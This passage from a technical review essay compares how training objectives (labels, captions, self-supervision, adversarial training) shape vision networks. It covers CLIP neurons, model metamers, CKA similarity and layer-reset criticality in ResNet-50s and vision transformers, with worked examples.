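- Another responds to scenes photographed from an elevated position, as in "from above".
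- A third responds to many copies of one object, whatever the object is.
- In the tenth layer, one unit responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to disco balls, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. They interpret these as units for morbidity and music.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that transformers trained only as classifiers have no such units, and that their features correspond to single objects or common backgrounds. They attribute the difference to the training objective, since matching captions requires more than naming one of 1,000 classes.

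The examples are good evidence that the CLIP models contain units with these top images, but much weaker evidence that other networks lack such units. The MLPs of ViT-Base alone contain 36,864 units, and Ghiasi and colleagues do not report how many they inspected in each network, how many they put in each category, or how often two people agreed about a unit. Researchers who look at enough units can find a few striking ones by chance, and they may look harder for abstract concepts in the network where they expect them.

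The labels also go beyond what the pictures show. A unit for elevated views may respond to the layout of a scene, which could help a network recognise a valley or a harbour even if its training included no prepositions. Researchers could test whether the unit is linked to the phrase "from above" by raising its activation and checking whether the image's similarity to captions with that phrase increases, much as Goh and colleagues did for emotions. The top photographs might also misrepresent the unit's usual behaviour, as they would have for the "Ghana" neuron. A stronger comparison would draw units at random from both kinds of transformer, hide which network each came from, and ask several people to classify photographs from the whole range of activations. Even then, the difference could come from CLIP's much larger and more varied training set.

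### Captions or the images that came with them

Goh and colleagues' only evidence about the objective came from an earlier version of CLIP, which was trained to predict the words of a caption instead of choosing the right caption from a batch. Its features looked similar, so the contrastive loss seems unnecessary for multimodal neurons. But both versions learned from captions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the images.

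In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP and SimCLR with the same ResNet-50 architecture, photographs and image alterations, and tuned the settings of both. CLIP still differed in that it needs a separate text encoder and has half as many wrong candidates per batch. The researchers then froze each image encoder and measured how well a linear classifier on top of it did on 12 other recognition tasks.

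With about 120,000 photographs from COCO, which has carefully written captions, average accuracy was 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP. CLIP's accuracy rose to 61.3% when it used one of five captions, chosen at random each time an image came up. With 100,000 photographs from Flickr, whose captions often describe little of what is in the picture, SimCLR reached 55.5% and CLIP only 34.7%. Replacing the captions with descriptions generated by another model raised CLIP to 54.8%, and five generated descriptions per image raised it to 58.8%. With more Flickr photographs, CLIP overtook SimCLR even with the original captions, and SimCLR did not catch up when trained on additional images.

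Since the replacement captions changed only the text, the result is direct evidence that the content of the captions affects what the encoder learns. But Santurkar and colleagues measured object recognition. They didn't look for multimodal neurons or test whether the encoders could read.

For another of CLIP's distinctive properties, captions turned out to matter little. CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when the test photographs come from a different source or are replaced by sketches. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of networks to match these photographs with their text and another to predict their labels, using the same image encoder. To compare networks of different accuracy, they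 calculated

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the new images} - \beta(\text{accuracy on ImageNet}),$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A network with $\rho = 0$ is only as robust as its ordinary accuracy predicts.

The networks trained with captions and those trained with labels followed roughly the same trend, and neither group came close to the original CLIP. The class name appeared in the text of 94% of the photographs. The captions may therefore have acted largely as noisy labels, and richer ones might have had more effect. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues trained SimCLR on 15 million Flickr images, then fitted it to labels obtained by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, and was about as robust. They conclude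 that the variety of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They didn't examine its multimodal neurons, so the origin of those neurons remains unsettled, but the experiment shows how easily an effect of the images can be mistaken for an effect of the captions.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the same 2 billion web images, using either CLIP, which also learns from captions, or DINOv2, a successor to DINO that uses only images. They froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model through a small trainable network, and trained the language model to answer questions about pictures. Four of the 16 tests involve reading text, documents or charts, and these bear most directly on written words. The following scores are for encoders with 2 billion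 parameters, each trained on 2 billion images, counting repeats.

| Training | Share of the image collection | Text and charts | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with captions | 100% | 36.1 | 53.0 |
| Images only | 100% | 26.8 | 50.8 |
| Images only, restricted to images with text | 50.3% | 33.2 | 53.4 |
| Images only, restricted to charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 40.4 | 53.7 |

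On the full collection, captions gave an advantage of 9.3 points on text and charts. Training without captions on images that contained more text removed that advantage. Scale also removed it, since an image-only encoder with 7 billion parameters closed the gap with CLIP after training on 8 billion images. Image-only training on ImageNet, where text is rarer, gave worse results, and larger encoders didn't improve them. An encoder can therefore learn to represent written text without captions if its training images contain enough of it.

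Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Fan and colleagues used a model trained on images and language to pick out the images with text, so the filtered sets depended indirectly on language. They also didn't train CLIP on the filtered sets, where captions might again have given it an advantage. The first problem doesn't affect the result for the largest encoder, which was trained on the unfiltered collection.

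These scores also don't measure whether an encoder has multimodal neurons. When a system answers a question about a shop sign, its image encoder only has to preserve the shapes of the letters, because the language model can supply the meaning of the word. An encoder could do this well but represent the word "spider" and a photograph of a spider with entirely separate units. A written word would then be less likely to change how the encoder classifies an object.

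Captions can connect an object with its written name, since similar captions can accompany a photograph of a spider and a poster with the word on it. Image-only training could also connect them when they appear in the same picture. DINO matches different crops of one image, and one crop of a comic-book cover may contain the title while another shows the hero. Units that respond to both would help match these crops. Researchers could test this with Fan and colleagues' encoders, because the versions trained with and without captions learned from the same images. They could look in both versions for units that respond to an object and its written name, then fit the same linear classifier to each and test it on photographs with misleading words written on them.

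## Self-supervised networks: what they share with supervised ones

Self-supervised networks learn without labels or captions, but their mistakes suggest that they recognise objects in much the same way as standard networks. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 standard ones on twelve kinds of distorted photographs and on pictures that separate shape from texture. The eight were ResNet-50s, some of them widened, trained with contrastive methods, and three of them were versions of SimCLR. Each had a linear classifier on top, fitted with ImageNet labels.

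The self-supervised networks were about as accurate as the standard ones on most distortions. The exception was SimCLR, which did much better with random noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering (which leaves only fine detail), although its training images had none of these distortions. The researchers later traced this advantage to SimCLR's augmentations (see the first section).

The networks also failed in the same way as the noise grew stronger. Each began to assign nearly every picture to a single category, "knife" for a standard ResNet-50 and "clock" for three of the self-supervised networks. People, by contrast, spread their wrong answers fairly evenly across categories.

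When an image combined a cat's shape with an elephant's skin texture, most self-supervised networks classified it by texture, as standard supervised networks do. SimCLR did so less often, in 58.3% to 61.2% of cases, but this was similar to the 60.7% for a standard Inception-V3. The test can detect an effect of the training objective. When Geirhos and colleagues applied it to five robust ResNet-50s in 2021, the networks with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape. They also handled random distortions worse, so relying on shape didn't make them more like people overall.

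### Errors on the same images

Two classifiers with equal accuracy can fail on entirely different images. But simply counting how often both are right or both are wrong is misleading, because accurate classifiers agree on most images anyway. Error consistency corrects for this. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, then

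$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction of images on which two classifiers would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. Suppose both are right on 950 of 1,000 images, so that $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.905$. If they share none of their 50 errors, they still agree on 90% of the images, but $\kappa$ is −0.05. If they share 20 errors, they agree on 94% and $\kappa$ is 0.37, and if they share all 50, $\kappa$ is 1.

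Geirhos and colleagues computed $\kappa$ for silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Pairs of people had an average $\kappa$ of 0.32. $\kappa$ was much lower between people and networks than between networks, and it was as high between a self-supervised and a standard network as between two networks of the same kind. The researchers took this last result as evidence that the two kinds of network process images similarly.

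Shared errors are consistent with shared mechanisms, but they don't rule out different ones, because $\kappa$ depends only on whether each answer is right. Two networks could both misclassify a silhouette of a bear, one because it relies on fur and the other because it relies on the lines of the face. Some pictures may also be hard for any network trained on ImageNet photographs. The classifiers on top of the self-supervised networks were trained on the same labels as the standard networks, so they may have selected the features that predict those labels and ignored whatever else the encoders represent.

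### Making a second image that matches the first

One way to study a network's internal mechanisms is to find which differences between images a layer ignores. Two different mixtures of light can look like the same colour because they have the same effect on the cells of the eye. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for neural networks, which are images that produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a given photograph but need not look like it.

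The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record all the activations $A$ of the chosen layer.
2. Start a second image as faint random noise around mid-grey, and record its activations $A'$.
3. Keep the weights fixed and change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce $\|A - A'\| / \|A\|$. Each of the 24,000 steps has a maximum length, which starts at 1 and halves every 3,000 steps.
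4. Keep the image only if its activations match the photograph's better than those of a million random pairs of training images match each other, and if the network puts both in the same category.

Every later layer computes its output from the matched layer, so the later activations match too. Activations in earlier layers can still differ. If the second image looks like noise, the network has discarded whatever makes the photograph recognisable to a person by the time it reaches the matched layer.

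This is close to the feature inversion that Engstrom and colleagues used on robust networks, but Feather and colleagues also measured whether people recognised the results. They used 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories. Participants saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of the 16 categories, so they would be right 6% of the time by guessing. Twelve such experiments on images had 270 participants in total, not counting people excluded for failing simple checks. The main comparisons by objective were as follows.

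| Training | Networks | Participants | Recognition of metamers from late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 5 architectures | 22 | near chance at the latest layers |
| Larger datasets, including two CLIP encoders | 5 | 21 | fell sharply with depth |
| Self-supervised: SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL | 3 ResNet-50s | 21 | approached chance |
| Self-supervised: IPCL | 1 AlexNet | 23 | approached chance |
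| Adversarial | 3 ResNet-50s, 2 AlexNets | 20 for each architecture | much better than for standard training, but below photographs |

Feather and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32, and training with captions and a much larger dataset did not prevent the decline in either. The self-supervised result is more surprising, because these methods train a network to ignore particular changes that people also ignore, such as cropping and shifts in colour, yet the metamers show that the networks ignore much more. Some self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers than their standard counterparts at intermediate layers, but this advantage was gone by the final layers.

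Training networks on photographs repainted in random styles makes them rely more on shape, but their metamers were just as hard to recognise, so reliance on texture doesn't explain the failure.

### What adversarial training changes

All five robust networks had more recognisable metamers than standard networks of the same architecture. Feather and colleagues also trained networks with random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, but this brought no comparable benefit. This control is valuable because the two kinds of training differed only in the direction of the perturbations.

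This result seems to conflict with Kaur and colleagues, who obtained recognisable gradients from a network trained with random noise. But their noise was far larger. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it has a typical $\ell_2$ length of about 194 on a 224×224 colour image, whereas one of the robust ResNet-50s here had a budget of 3. Random noise may well help if it is large enough.

Feather and colleagues tested whether adversarial training only makes metamers smoother, since those of standard networks are full of fine grain. They made metamers for a standard AlexNet with an added penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. People recognised these more often than metamers made without the penalty, but less often than those of a robust AlexNet.

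More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks were higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified AlexNets, neither of them adversarially trained, were about equally robust, but the one that blurs its feature maps before shrinking them had much more recognisable metamers than the one that starts with fixed filters and noise modelled on the visual cortex. Similar robustness therefore doesn't imply that two networks have features people can read equally well.

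The evidence on robust training is less formal for CLIP, because Croce and colleagues presented example pictures and not recognition scores. They inverted their adversarially fine-tuned encoder from different random starting images and recovered several pictures for the same target vector. All kept the original content, but some were mirror images of others, a difference a person would also ignore when naming an object.

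### Whether other networks recognise the images

A metamer that people can't recognise might still contain patterns that neural networks generally use. Feather and colleagues checked this by giving each network's metamers to all the others. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from the standard ResNet-50 or the self-supervised ResNet-50s. They did much better with metamers from the robust ones. Across 219 layers from the various networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised too.

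Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a standard network ignores is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks. Other networks recognise metamers from adversarially trained networks better than those from standard networks, which wouldn't happen if the training had only replaced old quirks with new ones.

It is less certain how specific the metamers are to the network that produced them. The reported averages pool results from recognising networks with different architectures and objectives, so they don't show whether a second standard ResNet-50, trained from another seed, would recognise the first one's metamers. The optimiser also finds only some of the images that match a photograph, and it may be more likely to find strange ones in some networks than in others.

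A later experiment supports the main conclusion. If each network ignores different things, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be more recognisable. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) optimised one image against three or four networks, taking ten steps on each before moving to the next and matching layers 80% of the way through each network. The resulting images were recognisable for a group of convolutional networks and for a group of robust ones, while images optimised against a single network were still unrecognisable. A group of standard vision transformers showed no such improvement, so sharing an objective and a general architecture isn't always enough to produce it.

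They measured recognition with other networks rather than with people. VGG19, the convolutional network they used for the single-network comparison, wasn't in the group, so one member of the group might have retained more of the photograph than VGG19 and produced some of the gain by itself. All the networks had learned from labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different training objective would change the result.

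### What this means for moving an intervention

Two networks can agree on every photograph and still respond differently to the same intervention. As an artificial example, suppose an image has only two properties: $x_1$, the strength of a visible shape, and $x_2$, the strength of a fine pattern that never occurs in photographs. Network A has a unit that computes $x_1 + x_2$, and network B has one that computes $x_1 - x_2$. Because $x_2$ is zero in any photograph, the two units respond identically to all photographs.

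For a photograph with $x_1 = 3$, the image with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ is a metamer for A because A's unit still outputs 3, but B's unit outputs −1. Similarly, a researcher trying to raise the output of A's unit might change the pixels so that both properties increase by 1. This raises A's output by 2 but leaves B's unchanged.

An intervention tailored to one network's quirks can thus have a different effect, or none, in another. The risk is greatest when the researcher chose a unit or direction by looking at optimised images, or when the edit pushes activations to values that no photograph produces. It is smaller when the edit changes activations as a photograph would. In the example, raising the unit from 3 to 5 has the same meaning in A and B, because a photograph with a stronger shape would cause that change in both. The metamer results are a reason to test each transferred edit, but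 they don't rule out that some will work.

### The depth at which the objectives part

Metamers show what a layer ignores, but not whether two layers arrange ordinary photographs in the same way. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and with labels, layer by layer, using three seeds for each method.

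Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), avoids having to match up individual units. For each layer it builds a table with the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, then centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for two layers,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

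CKA is 1 when the layers place the images in the same arrangement, even if the units are in a different order or the whole arrangement is rotated. For two layers with one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation between the units. It would be 1 for networks A and B above, because it is computed only from the images supplied.

Grigg and colleagues compared SimCLR and supervised ResNets by measuring both the correction each block computes and the sum it passes on. The sums were similar through most of the depth, but the corrections were similar only in the first few blocks. Different seeds alone don't explain the difference in corrections, because two supervised networks with different seeds still had similar corrections in corresponding blocks. The researchers conclude that the two methods reach similar representations by different steps.

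Some of that similarity may carry over from earlier layers. Suppose both networks have a running total of (10, 0), and one block adds (1, 0) while its counterpart adds (0, 1). The two additions are at right angles, but the new totals, (11, 0) and (10, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.995. If each block changes the total only slightly, layers that start out similar will stay similar for some time, whatever the blocks add. Resetting the blocks can separately test whether the two networks depend on them to the same extent.

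In the last of the four stages, which contains three of the 16 blocks, the sums diverge quickly as well. Grigg and colleagues traced this to the objectives with two further measurements. First, they altered the same test images in two different ways and compared the resulting activations. In SimCLR, the activations became more alike with depth, most of all in the final layers. In the supervised network, they became less alike until the last stage, where their similarity rose slightly, even though the alterations used for this network were weaker. Second, they compared each layer's activations with an ideal arrangement in which all images of a class have identical activations. Both networks moved closer to this arrangement throughout, but the supervised network did so much faster in the last stage.

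In both networks, a linear classifier fitted to each layer became more accurate with depth. The last stages of both therefore make the classes easier to separate, even though they differ in their overall arrangement. The networks in the comparison of errors were trained on ImageNet, but this helps explain how they could behave so similarly, because a linear classifier needs only the directions that separate the classes.

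The divergence isn't purely an effect of the objective, because SimCLR trained for 1,300 passes through the data with strong augmentations and the supervised networks for 300 passes with weak ones. Training a supervised network with SimCLR's augmentations would show how much of the difference remains when the augmentations match. CIFAR-10 is also small and simple. On ImageNet, Feather and colleagues found differences in metamers at intermediate layers, where the two kinds of network are most alike on CIFAR-10 as measured by CKA. The data may be the reason, or CKA may miss differences that appear only with unusual images. Joining the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other would test more directly whether the similarity is useful to the network.

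### Fine and coarse detail in CLIP and DINOv2

A comparison of larger transformers also places the difference between objectives at the end of the network, but for a less convincing reason. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) tested how accurately the amount of coarse and fine detail in an image can be predicted from different layers of two CLIP encoders and DINOv2. They converted 10,000 photographs to greyscale, split each into 12 bands of spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to the finest grain, and computed each band's share of the total energy. They then fitted a linear model to predict these shares from a layer's activations. The scores below are correlations between predicted and true shares in held-out ImageNet photographs, averaged over the bands.

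| Encoder | Patch embedding | Middle | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

In all three encoders, the information becomes much easier to read by the middle of the network and harder again towards the end. They differ only at the last step. CLIP's output is a linear projection of its last layer to a smaller vector, and it loses no more than random projections to the same size do. DINOv2's score drops by 0.087 at that step.

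However, the columns use different tokens for the two kinds of encoder. At the middle and last layers, Kitessa and Zhao took the class token for CLIP but the average of the patch tokens for DINOv2, using DINOv2's class token only for the output. DINOv2's drop is therefore a difference between two kinds of token in the same layer. The class-token figures at the last layer are 0.520 and 0.568 for the two CLIP models and 0.508 for DINOv2. On a second set of photographs, from COCO, DINOv2's figure is 0.553, between the CLIP models' 0.543 and 0.570.

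A like-for-like comparison leaves little difference for the training objective to explain. Testing for an effect would require measuring both kinds of token in all three encoders. The patch averages would need careful interpretation, because a few outlier tokens in such networks carry little information about their own part of the image. The encoders also differ in training data and patch size. Even if a linear model can predict the amount of fine detail from a layer, the network may not use that information.

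## Fifty ResNet-50s with one layer at a time reset

Two networks can learn similar representations and still depend on different layers. Researchers can test this dependence by resetting one layer at a time and measuring how much the network's predictions change.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) tested two versions of this reset. Re-initialisation restores the random values the layer had before training, and re-randomisation draws new ones from the same distribution. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Re-initialising the first layer also greatly reduced accuracy, but re-initialising a later one made little difference, presumably because the other layers had adapted to its starting values.

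Zhang and colleagues reset whole blocks in ResNets. Many blocks could be reset in either way with little harm, probably because the shortcut still passes on a block's input when the correction $F(x)$ is random. On ImageNet, re-initialising one block raised the error rate of a ResNet-50 from 34.7% to 38.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The average increase for a ResNet-152 was smaller, from 31.7% to 32.4%. Both averages exclude the first block of each stage, where the shortcut has its own trained weights. The claim that whole blocks can be randomised without loss therefore fits the ResNet-152 better than the ResNet-50.

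Task difficulty also affected which blocks were sensitive to a reset. In small ResNets, many blocks that withstood a reset after training on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to one after training on ImageNet. According to *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026), the division into critical and dispensable layers also appears in vision transformers and transformers trained on text.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept training simple in their main experiments, without batch normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs) or weight decay (which keeps weights small). In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024), Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues asked whether the way a network is trained changes which layers it needs. They took fifty networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on essentially the same ImageNet photographs, and reset each convolution and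 the final linear layer, one at a time.

### How criticality is calculated

Gavrikov and colleagues compared the probabilities that a network assigns to the 1,000 categories before and after a reset. If $p_i$ is the list of probabilities for image $i$ in the intact network, and $q_i$ is the list after resetting the layer, the layer's criticality is the average cosine distance between them:

$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( 1 - \frac{p_i \cdot q_i}{\|p_i\|\,\|q_i\|} \right).$$

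They used $N = 10{,}000$ images from the ImageNet validation set and averaged the result over three random draws of the new weights. A criticality of 0% means the reset changes nothing, and values near 100% mean the new probabilities have almost nothing in common with the old ones.

Take a classifier with only two categories that gives an image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). If a reset changes them to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is

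$$1 - \frac{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4}{\sqrt{0.82}\,\sqrt{0.52}} \approx 0.11,$$

although the predicted category is still the same. If the reset changes them to (0.1, 0.9), the distance is about 0.78. Accuracy would not register the first change at all. It would also miss a reset that turns one wrong answer into another, which the cosine distance detects.

The measure depends on how confident the network was before the reset. Suppose a reset lowers the score of the leading category by 2. If that category was ahead by 4, the distance is 0.007, but if it was ahead by 1, the other category takes the lead and the distance is 0.35. A less confident network can therefore have higher criticality even if resets change its scores by the same amount. This matters for the adversarially trained networks, because earlier work cited by Gavrikov and colleagues shows that robust networks are less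 overconfident than standard ones.

### Results for each kind of training

The fifty networks fall into five groups.

| Training | Networks | ImageNet accuracy | Criticality compared with the original recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet recipe | 1 | 76.2% | |
| Adversarial | 15 | 54.5–75.8% | rises with the attack budget, mainly in stages 1 and 2 |
| Labels, with unusual image alterations | 18 | 60.2–78.1% | usually a little higher, including in some of the deepest layers |
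| Self-supervised | 6 | 68.9–75.3% | slightly higher in early layers, with many dispensable layers in stages 2 to 4 |
| Labels, with improved recipes | 10 | 77.6–80.3% | higher in the first blocks, lower in deeper layers |

The adversarial group provides the best evidence about an objective because its networks form a graded series of attack budgets. It includes a control with a budget of zero, nine networks with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5, and five with per-pixel budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Average criticality rose with the budget for both types of budget. Most of the increase was in the first two stages, with a slight increase in the third. In the fourth, criticality changed little and tended to fall.

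Lower confidence could explain part of the rise in average criticality, but it would tend to raise criticality at every depth, so it doesn't easily explain why the fourth stage behaves differently. Lower accuracy is also an unlikely explanation. The rank correlation between average criticality and accuracy was −0.46 across all fifty networks but only −0.17 without the adversarial group, so networks that are inaccurate for other reasons don't seem to be much more sensitive to resets.

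Gavrikov and colleagues interpret the trend as showing that robust networks use more of their capacity, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that robust training needs a larger network. Redundancy might partly explain the trend. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and increased it in the late ones. If a robust network has fewer features in its early layers, it may have fewer substitutes when one of those layers is reset. That would make the early layers more critical and the late layers slightly less critical, as in the ResNet-50s, but nobody has measured both criticality and the number of effective features in the same networks.

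Among the self-supervised networks, DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV had many dispensable layers in the last three stages, while SimCLRv2 had none anywhere in the network. MoCo v3 and SimCLRv2 are both contrastive methods trained without labels, so neither the type of loss nor the absence of labels can explain the difference between them. Like DINO, networks trained on labels with improved recipes, which combine many adjustments and often train for longer, depended more on their first blocks and less on deeper layers.

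The most striking exception was PixMix, which mixes training photographs with fractals and other intricate patterns. In the last block of the third stage, the 3×3 convolution had an average criticality of 36% across the fifty networks, but 95% in one trained with PixMix. The PixMix networks had the highest average criticality and no dispensable layers, even though they learned to predict ordinary labels. Changing the training images can therefore affect a network's dependence on its layers at least as much as switching from labels to self-supervision.

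### Whether the trends are opposite

Gavrikov and colleagues' detailed results support a narrower contrast between adversarial training and self-supervision than their abstract, which describes the two as having opposite effects. Both make early layers more critical, and neither makes the fourth stage as a whole more critical. The clear difference is in the middle of the network. Adversarial training raises criticality in the second stage and slightly in the third, whereas with DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV, many layers there can be reset with little effect. Average criticality over all layers doesn't show where the changes occur. It would rise in a network that depends more on its first stage and as much as before on the rest, and it could stay the same in one that depends more on its first stage and less on its last.

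The resets show that the self-supervised networks DINO, MoCo v3 and SwAV can reach about the accuracy of a standard network while depending on their layers quite differently. The previous section described how SimCLR and supervised ResNets diverge in their last stage but behave similarly. The resets can't confirm this for SimCLR at the level of layers, because its successor is the exception in the self-supervised group.

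### What else could affect the measurements

Gavrikov and colleagues left the batch-normalisation layers as trained, because resetting them could stop signals from passing through the network properly. At test time, these layers subtract a stored average from each channel, divide by a stored standard deviation, and apply a trained scale and offset. The stored values come from the trained convolution, so they no longer match its output once its weights are random. If a channel's values had a standard deviation of 0.1 in training but 1 with random weights, the normalised channel varies ten times as much as it did in training. How much a reset disrupts the network therefore depends partly on the size of the layer's trained weights, which varies with weight decay and other settings in the training recipe. A trained scale near zero has the opposite effect, because the channel's output then barely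 varies whatever the convolution does.

The evidence on how much batch normalisation affects sensitivity to resets is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues added batch normalisation and weight decay, their ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet fell from 34.8% to 25.0%, and the network still divided sharply into critical and dispensable blocks. However, *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports that batch normalisation makes speech-recognition networks more sensitive to resets. All fifty ResNet-50s have batch normalisation, so its presence can't explain the differences between them, but its interaction with each training recipe might.

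The random draws were another source of variation. Gavrikov and colleagues report a standard error of up to 45% for a few layers in particular networks. Three values between 0 and 100% can't have a standard error above 33%, so this figure is probably a standard deviation. Either way, the spread is large. For example, three draws of 5%, 10% and 85% have an average of 33% and a standard deviation of 45%. A network with these results tolerates some random weights in that layer but not others, although the average would suggest that the layer is moderately important.

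More draws would solve that problem, but they wouldn't show how much criticality varies between networks trained the same way from different seeds. The comparison has essentially one network per recipe, so it lacks the control recommended in the first section. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) reset single convolutions in a ResNet-18 and found a similar pattern after changing the optimiser or the initialisation scheme. A new seed alone is therefore unlikely to have a much larger effect, though a ResNet-50 may be less stable in its middle layers. The steady trend across attack budgets is also hard to attribute to chance, but the contrast between SimCLRv2 and the other self-supervised networks depends on a single SimCLRv2 model.

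For the self-supervised networks, the result also depends on the classifier that researchers fitted on top with ImageNet labels. A layer might contribute a lot to the encoder's output and still appear dispensable because the classifier ignores what it contributes, such as an object's position. Comparing the encoder's output vectors before and after a reset would avoid this problem. The fifty networks don't include a CLIP model, so the experiment can't show how training with captions affects the result.

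### Criticality and good generalisation

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that higher criticality might be a sign of a better network, since PixMix improves several kinds of robustness as well as accuracy. To support this, they cite Chatterji and colleagues, who instead found that networks with lower criticality generalised better.

Their definition is also different. It measures how far a layer's weights can move back towards their initial values, and how much random noise they can tolerate on the way, before the training error exceeds a chosen limit. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^F$ are the initial and final weights, the layer's criticality is the smallest value of

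$$\frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta^F - \theta^0\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

for which the network still performs well with weights $(1-\alpha)\,\theta^0 + \alpha\,\theta^F$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the initial and final weights are a distance of 10 apart and the layer tolerates noise of 0.1. If it has to stay halfway between them ($\alpha = 0.5$), its criticality is 2,500. If it can go nine tenths of the way back ($\alpha = 0.1$), its criticality is 100.

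Chatterji and colleagues added these values up over all layers and used the total to rank architectures by how well they generalise. They expect a network whose layers can return almost to their starting points to do better on new data, because it has in effect fitted less to its training data. They compared architectures, while Gavrikov and colleagues later compared training methods, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. But the earlier work gives no reason to prefer a network with more critical layers.

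### Which layers keep their role

Comparing the fifty networks directly tests whether a layer's importance in one network carries over to the layer at the same position in another. For some layers, it did. The opening convolution, the final linear layer and the shortcut convolution at the start of the first stage were critical in every network. The first convolution of each later stage and the later shortcut convolutions were usually critical too, with more exceptions in deeper layers.

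The architecture explains much of this. In an ordinary block, resetting a convolution damages only the correction $F(x)$. At the start of a stage, the shortcut has its own convolution, and resetting that convolution scrambles the sum built up by all the earlier layers. The opening convolution and the final linear layer have no shortcut around them. There is therefore good reason to expect these layers to matter in an untested ResNet-50, whatever its training objective.

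The importance of most other layers depended on the training, and no layer was dispensable in all fifty networks. A layer found dispensable in one network therefore can't be assumed dispensable in another with the same architecture. For example, an engineer who compresses a DINO ResNet-50 by removing layers from its third stage would have to repeat the resets on a PixMix or robust ResNet-50 to find which of its layers, if any, are dispensable.

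The single-layer results also don't show which layers can be reset together, because two layers might each be dispensable only when the other is there to do the same work. Zhang and colleagues could reset about half the blocks of a ResNet-152 together with moderate loss, but only after trying different groupings. Resetting all the individually dispensable blocks at once worked badly.

### Removing blocks from transformers

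Gavrikov and colleagues named vision transformers as a next step. Viespoli and Nanni (2026) have since studied a related intervention in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removing entire blocks so that only the shortcut remains. They measured the cosine similarity between each block's input and output on 512 images, then removed the blocks that changed their input least.

Two of their networks, ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, have the same 12-block architecture and both learned from labels. ViT-Base trained on a larger image collection before ImageNet, while DeiT-Base trained only on ImageNet with stronger augmentation and regularisation. Removing one block lowered ViT-Base's accuracy by 7 percentage points, and removing four reduced it to 3.3%. DeiT-Base could lose about twice as many blocks before its accuracy collapsed. Training therefore affects how dispensable blocks are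 in transformers too, even when the objective is the same, though these two networks differ in both data and training recipe.

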